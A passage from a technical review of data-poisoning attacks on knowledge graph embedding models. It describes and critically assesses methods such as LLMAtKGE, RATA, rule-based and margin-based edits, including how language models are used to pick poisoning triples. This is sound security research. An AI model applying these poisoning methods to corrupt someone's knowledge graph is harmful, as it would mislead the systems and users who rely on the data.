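To add a triple, the attacker copies the one selected by the rule and replaces one entity, as Bhardwaj and colleagues did. They chose the new entity by comparing embeddings, but here the attacker takes it from a randomly drawn triple, so entities with many triples come up more often. The attacker rejects an entity that already appears in the same role with the same relation. Starting from Sawashiro's birthplace, for example, the attacker might add (Sawashiro, born in, Carbohydrate), because no triple in the graph gives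 Carbohydrate as a birthplace. Betz and colleagues call the result a "senseless statement" about one of the target's entities.

As with CRIAGE's additions, checking entity types could catch many such triples. *MaSS* (You, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) addresses this weakness in an attack that promotes false facts. As in the composition attack, the attacker adds a path of triples from which the model should infer the false fact, but does so without access to the victim model. The attacker favours plausible triples, requires the path to make semantic sense and tries to leave the model's other predictions unchanged. The researchers tested the method on six KGE models and argue that how plausible the path's triples are determines whether the attack succeeds.

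### Choosing triples by their text

An attacker can also use entity names and descriptions. PLM-Attack, introduced in *Exploiting Pre-Trained Language Models for Black-Box Attack against Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), uses a pretrained language model to turn the text of each triple into a vector, then compares these vectors to look for influential triples in the target's neighbourhood. It resembles the cosine attack of Bhardwaj and colleagues, but uses text embeddings instead of the victim model's embeddings.

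PLM-Attack also uses random walks to take the graph's structure into account, because similar wording doesn't always mean strong evidence. A random walk starts at an entity and repeatedly follows a randomly chosen triple to a neighbour. Entities close together in the graph tend to appear in the same walks, even if their names have nothing in common.

*LLMAtKGE* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) instead asks a language model to choose the triple and explain its choice. An entity in FB15k-237 may have too many neighbouring triples to fit into the prompt, and long lists also made the model indecisive. In one test, the target was that "throbbing" is a derivationally related form of "throb". The model's output included "I'm really confused now" and switched back and forth between two candidates.

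LLMAtKGE therefore shortens the list of candidates first. It uses Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to turn the target and its neighbouring triples into vectors, then keeps the candidates with the highest cosine similarity to the target. Li and colleagues tried lists of three, five and ten candidates for WN18RR, and five, ten and thirty for FB15k-237.

Earlier methods fine-tuned language models with the help of a simple KGE model. Li and colleagues argue that this puts too much weight on similar meaning. In their example, the embedding of "20th United States Congress" is closest to that of "21st United States Congress", not to those of the members of the 20th Congress. To avoid this, they fine-tune Llama to judge whether triples are true and give it information about the surrounding graph. Let A be a table that marks which entities share a triple, with each entity also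 linked to itself, and let D contain the number of links of each entity. The method computes

Ã = D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2)

H⁽ᵏ⁾ = Ã H⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾

where each row of H is the vector of one entity. Every multiplication by Ã mixes an entity's vector with those of its neighbours. If the graph links Tokyo to Japan and Japan to Asia, Tokyo's vector contains information from Japan after one multiplication and from Asia after two. Small networks combine the vectors for different distances, using learned weights, and turn the result into a prefix that Llama processes before the text of the triple. Fine-tuning took about three hours on WN18RR and eight on FB15k-237, on a machine with five graphics cards. AnyBURL needed 100 seconds for its rules.

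The starting vectors, H⁽⁰⁾, are TransE embeddings. An attacker can train TransE on the public graph, so the method still needs nothing from the victim model. But it relies on a surrogate KGE model, even though the final choice comes from a language model.

### Deleting a link between "pyrexia" and "feverish"

In one example, Li and colleagues target the WordNet triple (feverish, derivationally related form, pyrexia), where "pyrexia" is the medical term for fever. Without fine-tuning, the filter ranked two triples linking "pyrexia" with "pyrectic" above the reversed target, (pyrexia, derivationally related form, feverish), but fine-tuning moved the reversed target to first place.

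A second language model, Qwen3-8B, then received the five remaining candidates as a multiple-choice question. It chose the reversed target on the grounds that the two directions support each other, so removing one should lower the victim model's confidence in the other. It rejected the "pyrectic" triples because they concern another word.

The explanation is easy to read but partly wrong. In WordNet, the relation "hypernym" links a word to a broader one. The explanation correctly describes (hyperpyrexia, hypernym, pyrexia) as meaning that hyperpyrexia is a kind of pyrexia. But it reverses the direction of (pyrexia, hypernym, symptom) and describes this correct triple as a possible error. The mistake didn't affect the choice.

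For the addition attack, the attacker replaces "pyrexia" in the reversed triple with a misleading word. The candidates are entities within three steps of the target's entities that are not direct neighbours. The attacker ranks them by three measures of how central they are to the graph:

- PageRank measures how often a random walker would visit an entity.
- Betweenness counts how many shortest paths run through it.
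- Closeness is higher when the average distance to other entities is shorter.

The attacker merges the top candidates from all three rankings and gives them to the language model. The model selected "unfitness" from 15 words, and its output gave the reason that this noun also concerns being unwell but its corresponding adjective is "unfit". The attacker therefore adds (unfitness, derivationally related form, feverish).

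The three measures appear to select many of the same entities, although Li and colleagues conclude from the size of the merged lists that the selections are largely different. Three lists of 30 would contain 90 different entities if they didn't overlap, but the merged lists contained only 46 on average for one graph and 58 for the other. The merged lists could also be this short if many targets had fewer than 30 candidates to begin with.

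### What the language model contributes

The prompt contains a worked example with the target (telephone, verb group, call). Its explanation supports deleting (call, verb group, telephone) because ConvE and similar models rely heavily on symmetric evidence. The prompt therefore already includes the pattern that solves the pyrexia example. In the throbbing example, the output cites the telephone example as a reason to prefer the reversed triple. The printed prompt also appears to contain a mistake, because its explanation supports option 1 but the answer is "3".

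Li and colleagues tested how the worked example and the entity descriptions affected deletions on WN18RR. The table gives the victim's MRR on the target triples after each attack.

| Prompt contains | DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Descriptions only | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Example only | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| Both | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.66 |

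The example made the attack stronger against the three multiplicative models, but the attack did most of its damage without it. Random deletions left those models with an MRR between 0.86 and 0.88. The descriptions alone weakened the attack on all four models. Li and colleagues suggest that the descriptions added little because the language model had probably learned WordNet's definitions during pretraining. That could explain why the descriptions didn't help, but not why they weakened the attack. If so, an attack that uses a language model may also draw on information that isn't in the training graph.

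In their main comparison, Li and colleagues report the lowest figure from each column, so they appear to have used the example-only prompt for the multiplicative models and the prompt with both examples and descriptions for TransE. An attacker with no feedback from the victim couldn't compare results to choose a prompt. The difference is small for the multiplicative models, but for TransE the example-only prompt did no better than random deletion, with both leaving an MRR of 0.73.

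The length of the candidate list mattered on FB15k-237. With five candidates, MRR was 0.70 for both DistMult and ComplEx, slightly higher than after random deletions. With ten, it fell to 0.65 for DistMult and 0.63 for ComplEx, and with thirty it was 0.64 and 0.65. A list of five probably leaves out useful triples, and extending the list beyond ten brings little further benefit.

Li and colleagues also tested the filter alone by deleting its top-ranked candidate without using Qwen. Fine-tuning improved these deletions in most cases, especially on WN18RR. Adding entity descriptions to the filter helped considerably on WN18RR but hardly on FB15k-237. The gains were smaller against TransE. Li and colleagues attribute this to language models comparing vectors by dot products, as multiplicative models do. Starting the filter from TransE embeddings did not remove this weakness.

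### Using rules against the whole test set

In the attacks above, the attacker must know which prediction to spoil. In *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2024) assume that the attacker knows neither the test triples nor the victim model. Without a target, the attacker tries to damage the patterns that support many predictions at once.

The attacker learns two-step rules with NCRL, a neural rule learner. NCRL samples paths through the graph and learns which single relation each sequence of relations implies. Its confidence values are learned attention scores, unlike AnyBURL's, which come from counts.

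To choose deletions, the attacker applies the 50 most confident rules for each relation to the graph. Each existing triple that a rule derives receives that rule's confidence as a score. The attacker then combines each triple's scores, for example by taking their average or maximum, and deletes the triples with the highest combined scores.

To spoil the prediction of Sawashiro's nationality, Betz and colleagues delete a triple in the rule's body, such as her birthplace, so that the rule no longer applies to her. Zhao and colleagues instead delete triples that the rule correctly derives, such as other people's recorded nationalities. If the graph lists the matching nationality for 76 of 100 people and the attacker deletes 38 of these triples, the proportion falls from 0.76 to 0.38. The model is then trained on less evidence that birthplace and nationality go together.

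For additions, the attacker creates false rules and adds triples that follow from them. One such rule might be that people were born in the country where they studied, which would produce the false triple (James Cameron, born in, USA). The attacker creates these rules by taking the ten least confident rules for each relation and replacing one relation in the body of each.

A random replacement often gives a rule that applies to nothing. For example, no entity can be both someone's birthplace and a person with a job. The attacker therefore chooses the relation that most often occurs with the original. If 200 entities have triples with the original relation and 150 of them also have triples with another, that other relation's correlation with the original is 0.75. Zhao and colleagues criticise the random replacements of Betz and colleagues because such replacements can produce ridiculous triples.

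### Results by type of model

Zhao and colleagues tested seven models. R-GCN and CompGCN are graph neural networks, which update each entity's vector using its neighbours. RNNLogic and NCRL learn rules and predict with them. The attacker deleted or added 10 per cent of the training triples, about 8,700 on WN18RR and 27,200 on FB15k-237. The table shows MRR over the whole test set, with the MRR after the same number of random edits in brackets.

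| Model | WN18RR, no attack | WN18RR, deletion | WN18RR, addition | FB15k-237, no attack | FB15k-237, deletion | FB15k-237, addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.20 | 0.18 (0.18) | 0.15 (0.19) | 0.29 | 0.27 (0.27) | 0.25 (0.25) |
| DistMult | 0.39 | 0.33 (0.36) | 0.24 (0.40) | 0.25 | 0.23 (0.23) | 0.24 (0.26) |
| ComplEx | 0.45 | 0.39 (0.40) | 0.33 (0.44) | 0.27 | 0.25 (0.25) | 0.26 (0.28) |
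| R-GCN | 0.37 | 0.30 (0.33) | 0.38 (0.36) | 0.28 | 0.25 (0.25) | 0.25 (0.26) |
| CompGCN | 0.46 | 0.38 (0.40) | 0.46 (0.44) | 0.35 | 0.32 (0.30) | 0.35 (0.35) |
| RNNLogic | 0.46 | 0.33 (0.40) | 0.39 (0.44) | 0.33 | 0.25 (0.29) | 0.32 (0.33) |
| NCRL | 0.23 | 0.24 (0.27) | 0.19 (0.21) | 0.41 | 0.34 (0.42) | 0.34 (0.36) |

Much of the damage from deletions came from losing a tenth of the graph, regardless of which triples the attacker chose. For ComplEx on WN18RR, random deletions lowered MRR by 4.8 percentage points and rule-based deletions by 6.2. On FB15k-237, random deletions lowered the MRR of both graph neural networks more than rule-based deletions did. The rule-based attack does slightly better there on Hits@10, the share of correct answers ranked in the top ten, which is the metric Zhao and colleagues emphasise.

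RNNLogic lost the most from deletions. On WN18RR, its Hits@10 fell by 31 per cent and its MRR by 29 per cent, although the text of the paper gives the fall in MRR as 21 per cent. Under the same attack, NCRL's Hits@10 hardly changed and its MRR rose slightly, so an average for rule-based models on WN18RR describes neither model well.

False rules were most effective against DistMult and ComplEx on WN18RR, where they reduced MRR by 38 and 26 per cent. Random additions had almost no effect on either model. The attack depended on the choice of replacement relation, as DistMult's MRR stayed at 0.40 when the attacker replaced relations at random. Of the graph neural networks, CompGCN lost about 1 per cent of its MRR on each graph. R-GCN lost nothing on WN18RR but 8 per cent on FB15k-237, a larger share than DistMult or ComplEx lost there.

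Zhao and colleagues conclude that most models withstand additions better than deletions, with TransE as the exception, but the result depends on the measure. DistMult's Hits@10 on WN18RR fell by 15 per cent after deletions and 10 per cent after additions, which supports their conclusion. Its MRR, however, fell by 15 per cent after deletions and 38 per cent after additions. The added triples apparently pushed many correct answers out of first place but left them in the top ten.

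The comparison with targeted attacks is less informative because Zhao and colleagues adapted the cosine and gradient attacks of Bhardwaj and colleagues to target random training triples instead of test triples. They also used TransE to compute these attacks, even when a different model was under attack. On WN18RR, the adapted attacks did less damage than random deletions to most of the models.

The attack's success also depends on which program learns the rules. When Zhao and colleagues replaced NCRL with RNNLogic, deletions on WN18RR left TransE with a Hits@10 of 0.47, compared with 0.42 for NCRL's rules and 0.45 for random deletions. On FB15k-237, deletions based on RNNLogic's rules raised the Hits@10 of the NCRL model from 0.54 to 0.56, while those based on NCRL's own rules reduced it to 0.48. The attack may therefore succeed against NCRL partly because it uses NCRL to learn the rules.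 On WN18RR, three-step rules also did less damage to TransE and DistMult than two-step rules did.

Memariani and colleagues object that learning rules and applying them across a large graph takes a lot of computation, and that the attack's effectiveness is limited by how well a compact set of rules can describe the graph.

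## Attacks that use returned scores or surrogate models

The attackers in the previous section choose their edits without any response from the victim model. An attacker with access to the victim's plausibility scores can use them to choose edits. Without that access, the attacker can train surrogate models and use their scores instead.

### Learning from the target's score

*Stealthy Targeted Data Poisoning Attack on Knowledge Graphs* (Banerjee, Chu and colleagues, 2021) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries sequences of actions and adjusts its choices to earn a higher reward. The program, RATA, lowers the score of one target triple by adding other triples to the graph. It never deletes any, because earlier research on ordinary graphs found deletions easy to detect.

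RATA is also designed to add triples that a moderator would not notice. Banerjee and colleagues assume that the moderator checks new triples with the KGE model itself, so they define the risk of adding a triple as one minus its score. For example, a triple that scores 0.9 carries a risk of 0.1. The attacker has a fixed risk budget for each target.

RATA learns from repeated attempts, called episodes:

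1. It starts with the unedited graph and the full risk budget.
2. It picks a triple to add by choosing a subject, then a relation, then an object. A separate neural network estimates the reward for each of these choices. On a graph the size of FB15k-237, this means comparing about 29,000 options instead of 50 billion triples.
3. It queries the risk of the triple, subtracts this from the budget and adds the triple to the graph.
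4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out or it has added 50 triples.
5. It obtains the target's score from a model trained on the edited graph, calculates the reward and adjusts its networks.

The reward is

(1 − 1/T + ε) × (target's score before − target's score after)

where T is the length of the episode and ε is a small constant. The first bracket favours long episodes, since a long episode can stay within the budget only if each triple carries little risk. If ε is 0.1 and the target's score falls from 0.9 to 0.5, an episode of length 2 earns 0.24 and one of length 10 earns 0.40.

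By default, RATA runs 100 episodes per target, so each target requires its score from 100 retrained models and up to 5,000 risk queries. Attacking 100 targets would require 10,000 retrainings, or about a week of computing if each takes one minute. Banerjee and colleagues do not report these totals or the running time.

An attacker could hardly do this to a live service. In each episode, the attacker would have to add the triples, wait for the owner to retrain the model, read the target's score and remove the triples. If the owner retrains once a week, 100 episodes take almost two years. A realistic attacker would have to run the episodes on a surrogate, and Banerjee and colleagues did not test whether triples chosen that way also work on the victim. They call RATA a black-box attack, but its networks also take the embeddings of the graph's triples as input, and the paper does not specify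 which model supplies these embeddings.

The table gives MRR for 100 targets drawn from the 500 test triples that each model scored highest. RATA's budget is a percentage of the risk of the earlier attacks.

| Graph and model | Before | Direct | CRIAGE | RATA, 70% of risk | RATA, 100% of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k, TransE | 0.33 | 0.27 | – | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| FB15k, TransR | 0.31 | 0.24 | – | 0.26 | 0.24 |
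| FB15k, DistMult | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| WN18, TransE | 0.41 | 0.29 | – | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| WN18, TransR | 0.44 | 0.30 | – | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| WN18, DistMult | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

With the full budget, RATA matched or beat the Direct attack in every case but reduced MRR less than CRIAGE did. With 70 per cent of the budget, it was usually weaker than the Direct attack. The comparison holds risk equal but not the number of edits. RATA may add up to 50 triples per target, and Banerjee and colleagues do not report how many it added. They also did not test random additions.

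They then removed the riskiest triples from the Direct and CRIAGE attacks until the attacks fit the same budgets. Both weakened faster than RATA, as expected, because neither accounts for risk.

### Random edits as a baseline

RATA needs a target whose score it can observe. A non-targeted attacker has no such target, and the simplest option is to edit triples at random. *Robustness Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embedding Models Under Non-targeted Attacks* (Kapoor, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) studies this case, and later researchers use random editing as a baseline for more selective attacks.

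The preprint *Performance Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embedding Approaches under Non-adversarial Attacks* (2024) changed between 1 and 64 per cent of the training examples in each batch, replacing either the subject or the relation of each chosen example with a random one. It tested five models on five graphs, with five runs for each setting.

The models withstood random changes well. On four of the five graphs, nearly all showed a clear fall in MRR once the share of changed examples reached 32 per cent. The decline began earlier on WN18RR and on FB15k-237, where two models lost accuracy from 8 per cent upwards. On NELL-995-h100, a sparse graph of automatically extracted facts, the changes had little or no effect. Changing a small share of examples even raised the MRR of some models, which Kapoor and colleagues attribute to the noise preventing overfitting.

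An attacker who could interfere with training would do far more harm, even with random changes. Kapoor and colleagues also inverted the labels of some examples, so that the model learned to accept every wrong object and reject the right ones. On WN18RR, inverting one example is equivalent to adding more than 40,000 false triples. On the three larger graphs, the smallest amounts of inversion tested brought MRR close to zero.

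### Corrupting triples from one score range

In *When Confidence Turns Against You*, Memariani and colleagues ask whether choosing triples by plausibility score can improve on choosing them at random. Their attacker scores every training triple and sorts the triples into ten equal-sized bins, from the lowest scores (bin 1) to the highest (bin 10). The attacker picks one bin, draws triples from it at random and corrupts each by replacing its subject, relation or object with a random alternative. Each edit therefore removes a true triple and usually adds a false one.

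The budget is 2, 4 or 6 per cent of the training triples. Each bin contains a tenth of the graph, so a 6 per cent budget means corrupting 60 per cent of a bin. For the baseline, Memariani and colleagues corrupt the same number of triples from the whole graph. They follow Kapoor and colleagues in this, but alter the training graph permanently.

They tested eight models on five graphs and trained every combination with six random seeds. They report 9,792 experiments in total, but five graphs would give 8,160, and six would give exactly 9,792.

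The table gives the relative fall in MRR on the full test set, in per cent, averaged over the eight models. "Best bin" means the most damaging of the ten bins for each model. UMLS is a small graph of medical concepts.

| Graph | Random, 2% | Best bin, 2% | Random, 6% | Best bin, 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KINSHIP | 3.3 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 13.4 |
| UMLS | 4.7 | 6.7 | 13.5 | 15.5 |
| FB15k-237 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
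| NELL-995-h100 | 2.1 | 7.1 | 6.9 | 12.2 |
| WN18RR | 3.7 | 10.3 | 13.7 | 19.4 |

DualE, which builds its vectors from dual quaternions (an extension of complex numbers), had the largest single drop, on WN18RR. At 6 per cent, it lost 44.5 per cent of its MRR with the best bin and 30.9 per cent with random corruption, compared with 13.5 and 12.2 per cent for DistMult on the same graph. Without DualE, the best bin's average advantage on WN18RR at 2 per cent shrinks from 6.5 to 2.3 percentage points.

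The most damaging bin depended on the graph. On the three denser graphs, KINSHIP, UMLS and FB15k-237, it was usually in the middle-to-high range, and bins 7 to 9 often did more harm than bin 10. On NELL-995-h100 and WN18RR, lower bins were often the most damaging, though this varied more between models. Memariani and colleagues suggest that removing the lowest-scoring triples does little harm because the model has barely learned them, while other triples support the highest-scoring ones. In a sparse graph, even a low-scoring triple may be one of the few that contain its entities.

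### Ten chances against one

The comparison favours the score-based attack, because Memariani and colleagues report its best result from ten bins but only one result for random corruption. Even if all the bins were equally harmful, chance would make some averages higher than others, and the table would show the highest. If the drop varied between runs with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, an average of six runs would have a standard error of 1.6, and the highest of ten such averages would typically be 2.5 points above the true value. This is about as large as the attack's advantage on UMLS and FB15k-237.

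Some of the results look noisy, because corrupting more triples sometimes did less damage. On WN18RR, DualE's MRR fell by 37.7 per cent when the attacker corrupted 2 per cent of the triples, but by only 32.4 per cent when the attacker corrupted 4 per cent. On FB15k-237, randomly corrupting 4 per cent of the triples lowered the MRR of Keci, a model that generalises DistMult and ComplEx, by 11.9 per cent, while corrupting 6 per cent lowered it by 9.3 per cent.

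The bins probably do matter to some extent. If they didn't, random corruption would do the most damage in about one in eleven of the 120 combinations of graph, model and budget, or about 11. It did so in five. Memariani and colleagues also compared each bin with random corruption in a paired t-test on matching seeds. On the dense graphs, the significant results cluster in the upper bins.

That clustering is better evidence than any individual test, because chance alone would make about 30 of the 1,200 comparisons significant in the harmful direction. Memariani and colleagues do not mention correcting for this. However, all ten bins in a setting share the same random runs, so if those runs happened to do little damage, several bins would look effective at once.

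An attacker has to choose a bin before the owner retrains the model, but the published figures come from choosing it afterwards by test performance. Based on the pattern in those results, the attacker could use upper bins on dense graphs and lower bins on sparse ones. Nobody has tested this rule on a graph that did not contribute to it. A fairer experiment would choose the bin using some runs and measure the damage on the others.

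Memariani and colleagues also did not query a victim model. They trained a surrogate for 100 epochs and used its scores to simulate those a service would return. They did not specify whether the surrogate used the same scoring function as the victim. If it did, the experiment represents an attacker who sees scores very close to the victim's. Otherwise, the attack used nothing from the victim and counts as black-box.

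Scores would also be harder to collect from a real service, because the owner could limit the number of queries or return only the top answers. The attacker must score about 60 per cent of the training graph to find enough triples in one bin for a 6 per cent budget. On FB15k-237, that is roughly 163,000 queries, and even a 2 per cent budget requires 54,000.

### Measuring a triple against its competitors

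Raw scores have another weakness, which Memariani and colleagues address in *Mind The Margins*. A score of 8 may be high for one relation and low for another, so sorting all triples by score mixes scales that are not comparable. They therefore compare each triple with the alternatives for the same subject and relation:

Sep(s, r, o) = f(s, r, o) − b(s, r)

Here b(s, r) is the 99th percentile of the scores f(s, r, e) over all entities e for which (s, r, e) is not in the training graph. They call Sep the separation margin. For example, suppose (Henriette, parent of, Violante) is now in the training graph and scores 5, and the 99th percentile for Henriette's other possible children is 3, so the margin is 2. If (Munich, located in, Bavaria) scores 8 but the 99th percentile for other locations is 9, its margin is −1. The Munich triple has the higher score, but the model separates Violante more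 clearly from the other candidates.

A triple can have a positive margin without being ranked first by the model. About 145 entities can score above the boundary on FB15k-237, and about 400 on WN18RR. In Nations, which has only 14 entities, the boundary lies close to the strongest competitor's score. The competitors can also include correct answers held out for testing.

The attacker sorts the training triples by margin and deletes 2 to 10 per cent of them, all from one of five regions: the lowest margins, the highest, or one of three bands in between. Memariani and colleagues tested these five options and random deletion on seven graphs and six models. For each setting, they report only the largest fall in MRR among the six options.

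These falls averaged 12.0 per cent. The most damaging deletions usually came from the three middle bands, which roughly agrees with the results for score bins on dense graphs. Random deletion was seldom the most damaging option, and the tables include its results only where it was. We therefore cannot tell from them how much more damage is caused by using the margin to choose deletions than by deleting the same number at random.

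Memariani and colleagues report 5,082 experiments, exactly one per configuration, so they apparently did not repeat any runs. This makes single figures unreliable for some models. For example, deleting 8 per cent of FB15k-237 reduced Keci's MRR by at most 12.3 per cent, while deleting 10 per cent reduced it by 60.9 per cent.

### Additions that improve the model

To add a triple, the attacker keeps a training triple's subject and relation and replaces its object with an entity from a chosen region of the margins. The most harmful additions reduced MRR by an average of 4.9 per cent, less than half as much as deletions did. Most came from the lowest region, where the new triple contradicts what the model has learned.

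Other additions raised MRR, by an average of 2.6 per cent for the best option in each setting. The MRR of ComplEx on WN18RR rose 15.1 per cent with additions equal to 2 per cent of the training set. Most of these gains came from the region with the highest margins. Memariani and colleagues explain that the graphs are incomplete, so an entity the model ranks highly may be a correct answer missing from the graph. In that case, adding it gives the model a true fact to learn from.

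The test procedure may have contributed to the gains. The attacker rejects candidates already in the training graph, but Memariani and colleagues mention no check against the test set. If the model's top candidate is a test triple, adding it to the graph lets the model train on the answer to a test question. Memariani and colleagues also do not say whether the filter set includes the added triples. If it does, wrong answers that used to outrank the correct one no longer count, and MRR rises even if the model has learned nothing.

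### Replacing the victim's scores with an ensemble

Memariani and colleagues repeated the study with an ensemble of surrogate models to test whether the attacker needs the victim's scores. Each surrogate computes the margin of every candidate triple. Because the surrogates use different scales, the attacker converts each one's margins into percentile ranks, then averages the ranks for each candidate. For example, a triple at the 90th, 50th and 40th percentiles of three surrogates has an average rank of 60. The attacker then forms the same five regions from these averages.

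The table compares the two versions by percentage change in MRR, averaged over the six models and five budgets, for the option with the strongest effect in each setting. CoDEx-S is a general-knowledge graph with about 2,000 entities.

| Graph | Deletion, victim's scores | Deletion, ensemble | Harmful addition, victim's scores | Harmful addition, ensemble | Helpful addition, victim's scores | Helpful addition, ensemble |
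|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nations | −9.7 | −9.7 | −5.6 | −6.3 | +3.5 | +3.1 |
| KINSHIP | −11.0 | −9.9 | −4.1 | −3.2 | +2.2 | +1.7 |
| UMLS | −14.7 | −14.8 | −4.2 | −3.1 | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| FB15k-237 | −11.6 | −13.1 | −4.9 | −6.5 | +2.2 | +3.0 |
| CoDEx-S | −11.0 | −10.0 | −4.0 | −4.1 | +3.4 | +2.8 |
| NELL-995-h100 | −9.4 | −10.0 | −5.5 | −5.2 | +2.9 | +6.8 |
| WN18RR | −16.5 | −19.6 | −5.8 | −5.6 | +1.9 | +7.9 |
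| All graphs | −12.0 | −12.5 | −4.9 | −4.9 | +2.6 | +3.9 |

On average, the attack was no less effective without the victim's scores. The ensemble did about one point less damage with deletions on KINSHIP and CoDEx-S, and three points more on WN18RR. With one run per setting, differences of this size may be due to chance. The gains from helpful additions on the two sparsest graphs were larger. Several models together may identify missing facts more reliably than one model, although they may also agree on more of the test triples.

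The two versions could also look alike because neither improves much on random editing. Both use the same random baseline and include random edits when selecting the strongest effect. Of the 210 deletion results, 18 are identical in the two versions, including Keci's loss of 60.9 per cent, the largest in the study. Random deletion probably produced most of these, so that loss probably did not depend on the separation margin.

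The ensemble version is a black-box attack as long as the surrogates learn only from the public graph. Memariani and colleagues do not list the surrogates. If one surrogate had the same scoring function and training settings as the victim, its margins would closely resemble the victim's, and the test would be easier than one against an unknown type of model.

Both 2026 studies compare their attacks only with random editing, not with a gradient-based attack or the rule-based attack of Zhao and colleagues. The closest existing test of a gradient-based non-targeted attack is Zhao and colleagues' comparison with adapted targeted attacks. A white-box attacker could do better by using influence functions to estimate how each training triple affects the average validation loss. This requires one inverse-Hessian calculation for the whole graph, instead of one per target, and then a gradient for each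 training triple, so the comparison should be computationally feasible.

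## White-box and black-box attacks compared on the same targets

The 2026 studies of score-based attacks include no white-box attack, so they don't measure how much an attacker gains from access to the model's internals. Studies of targeted attacks do compare white-box and black-box methods directly. Betz and colleagues ran their rule-based attack and seven white-box attacks on the same target triples. Li and colleagues later compared three black-box attacks with two white-box ones.

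### One test for every attack

Betz and colleagues took their test, including the code and settings, from Bhardwaj and colleagues. It has five steps:

1. Train the victim model on the original graph.
2. Find the test triples for which the model ranks both the correct subject and the correct object first, and draw 100 of them at random as targets.
3. Choose one edit per target with the attack under test, either a deletion or an addition. The edited triple must share an entity with the target.
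4. Make all the edits at once and retrain the model with the same settings.
5. Rank the targets again and calculate their MRR.

Each target has two rankings, one for its subject and one for its object, so the MRR is an average of 200 reciprocal ranks. It starts at 1.00 and falls by 0.0025 if one correct answer drops from first to second place.

Testing the targets one at a time would take 100 training runs per attack, so step 4 makes all the edits together. An edit meant for one target can then affect another, but Betz and colleagues argue that this happens rarely, if at all, with so few targets.

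### A fall in MRR without an attack

Betz and colleagues found that the original code used different filter sets (the known true triples excluded from a ranking) to choose the targets and to measure the damage. The first set contained all the training, validation and test triples, while the second left out the deleted triples and every test triple that was not a target.

Suppose (Henriette, parent of, Violante) is a target and the training graph lists another child, Maximilian. The model scores Maximilian 6 and Violante 5. While the Maximilian triple is in the filter set, the evaluator ignores him and Violante ranks first. If the attacker deletes that triple, the code also drops it from the filter set, and Maximilian counts as a wrong answer that outranks Violante. Her reciprocal rank falls to 0.5 even if nobody retrains the model. A third child, recorded in a test triple that is not a target,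 would lower her rank in the same way. With 100 targets on FB15k-237, the code dropped 20,338 of the 20,438 test triples from the filter set, whatever the attack.

To measure the effect, Betz and colleagues chose deletions for ComplEx on FB15k-237 and switched to the smaller filter set without retraining the model.

| | MRR | Hits@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, full filter set | 1.000 | 1.000 |
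| Original model, smaller filter set | 0.756 | 0.605 |
| Model retrained after the attack, smaller filter set | 0.619 | 0.475 |

The filter set alone accounts for 0.244 (64 per cent) of the 0.381 fall in MRR. The other 0.137 combines the effects of the deletions and retraining.

The flaw could also distort the comparison between attacks. Betz and colleagues point out that an attacker could simply delete a training triple that answers the same query as the target and has a higher score. The deleted triple's answer would then count as wrong and rank above the target, at least until retraining lowered its score. The similarity attacks may have benefited from this without being designed to, because a triple that shares the target's relation and one of its entities answers the same query and is likely to look similar to the target.

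The published figures fit this suspicion. On FB15k-237, Bhardwaj and colleagues found that deletions chosen by feature cosine left DistMult's MRR 0.10 lower than random deletions near the target did. In the corrected test, that difference shrank to 0.04. It also shrank from 0.08 to 0.04 for ComplEx and from 0.07 to 0.03 for ConvE. The two studies drew different targets, so these figures don't prove the suspicion.

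WN18RR was much less affected. When Bhardwaj and colleagues deleted random triples from anywhere in the graph, the three multiplicative models kept an MRR between 0.96 and 0.99 on WN18RR, but only between 0.63 and 0.68 on FB15k-237. A WN18RR entity has few triples, so a query about it probably has few other correct answers that deletion could remove from the filter set. The 2021 results for WN18RR are therefore still fairly reliable, while those for FB15k-237 greatly overstate the damage. For example, random deletions near the target left ComplEx with an MRR of 0.65 on FB15k-237 in the original test and 0.87 in the corrected one.

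### The corrected test

For deletions, Betz and colleagues keep the filter set unchanged, so MRR stays at 1.00 unless retraining changes the ranks. For additions, they put the new triples into the filter set. Otherwise, a model that had merely memorised a false triple might rank it above the target, which would count as damage. The rule also matches how people use link prediction, which is to find triples that the graph does not yet contain.

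When they ran the original code several times, the results varied substantially, so they report averages over five runs. Their tables do not include the spread. Bhardwaj and colleagues do not mention repeated runs.

As a baseline, they also retrained the model on unchanged data and ranked the targets again. On WN18RR, this left MRR between 0.98 and 1.00. On FB15k-237, it lowered MRR to between 0.82 and 0.87, probably because some of the targets had ranked first partly by luck.

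The corrected comparison covers only some of the known white-box attacks. Betz and colleagues left out gradient rollback because its inventors had warned them of possible mistakes in the implementation by Bhardwaj and colleagues. They also left out CRIAGE and influence functions. Omitting influence functions probably matters little, since Bhardwaj and colleagues had found that they did about as much damage as gradient similarity. The victim models were ComplEx, DistMult and ConvE, so the corrected results don't show how the attacks compare on TransE or any other additive model.

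### Different seeds, different answers

In *Link Prediction or Perdition*, Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026) measured how much retraining changes a model's predictions when there is no attack. They trained seven types of model with five random seeds on WN18RR, FB15k-237 and CoDEx-S. The seeds controlled the starting vectors, the order of the training triples, the choice of corrupted triples and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model during training.

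MRR over the whole test set varied little between runs. For ComplEx, its standard deviation was 0.001 on both WN18RR and FB15k-237. Individual predictions were far less stable. For most combinations of model and graph, two runs gave the same top answer to at most about 60 per cent of queries. TransE was an exception, with agreement between 80 and 100 per cent.

Changing only one of the four sources of randomness caused about as much instability as changing all of them, and so did moving the training to a different type of graphics card with every seed fixed. Fixing the seeds is therefore not enough to make two training runs comparable. It may help even less in an attack test, because deleting triples also changes which triples the model processes together. This could explain why Lawrence and colleagues saw so many top answers change after one random deletion, despite fixing their seeds.

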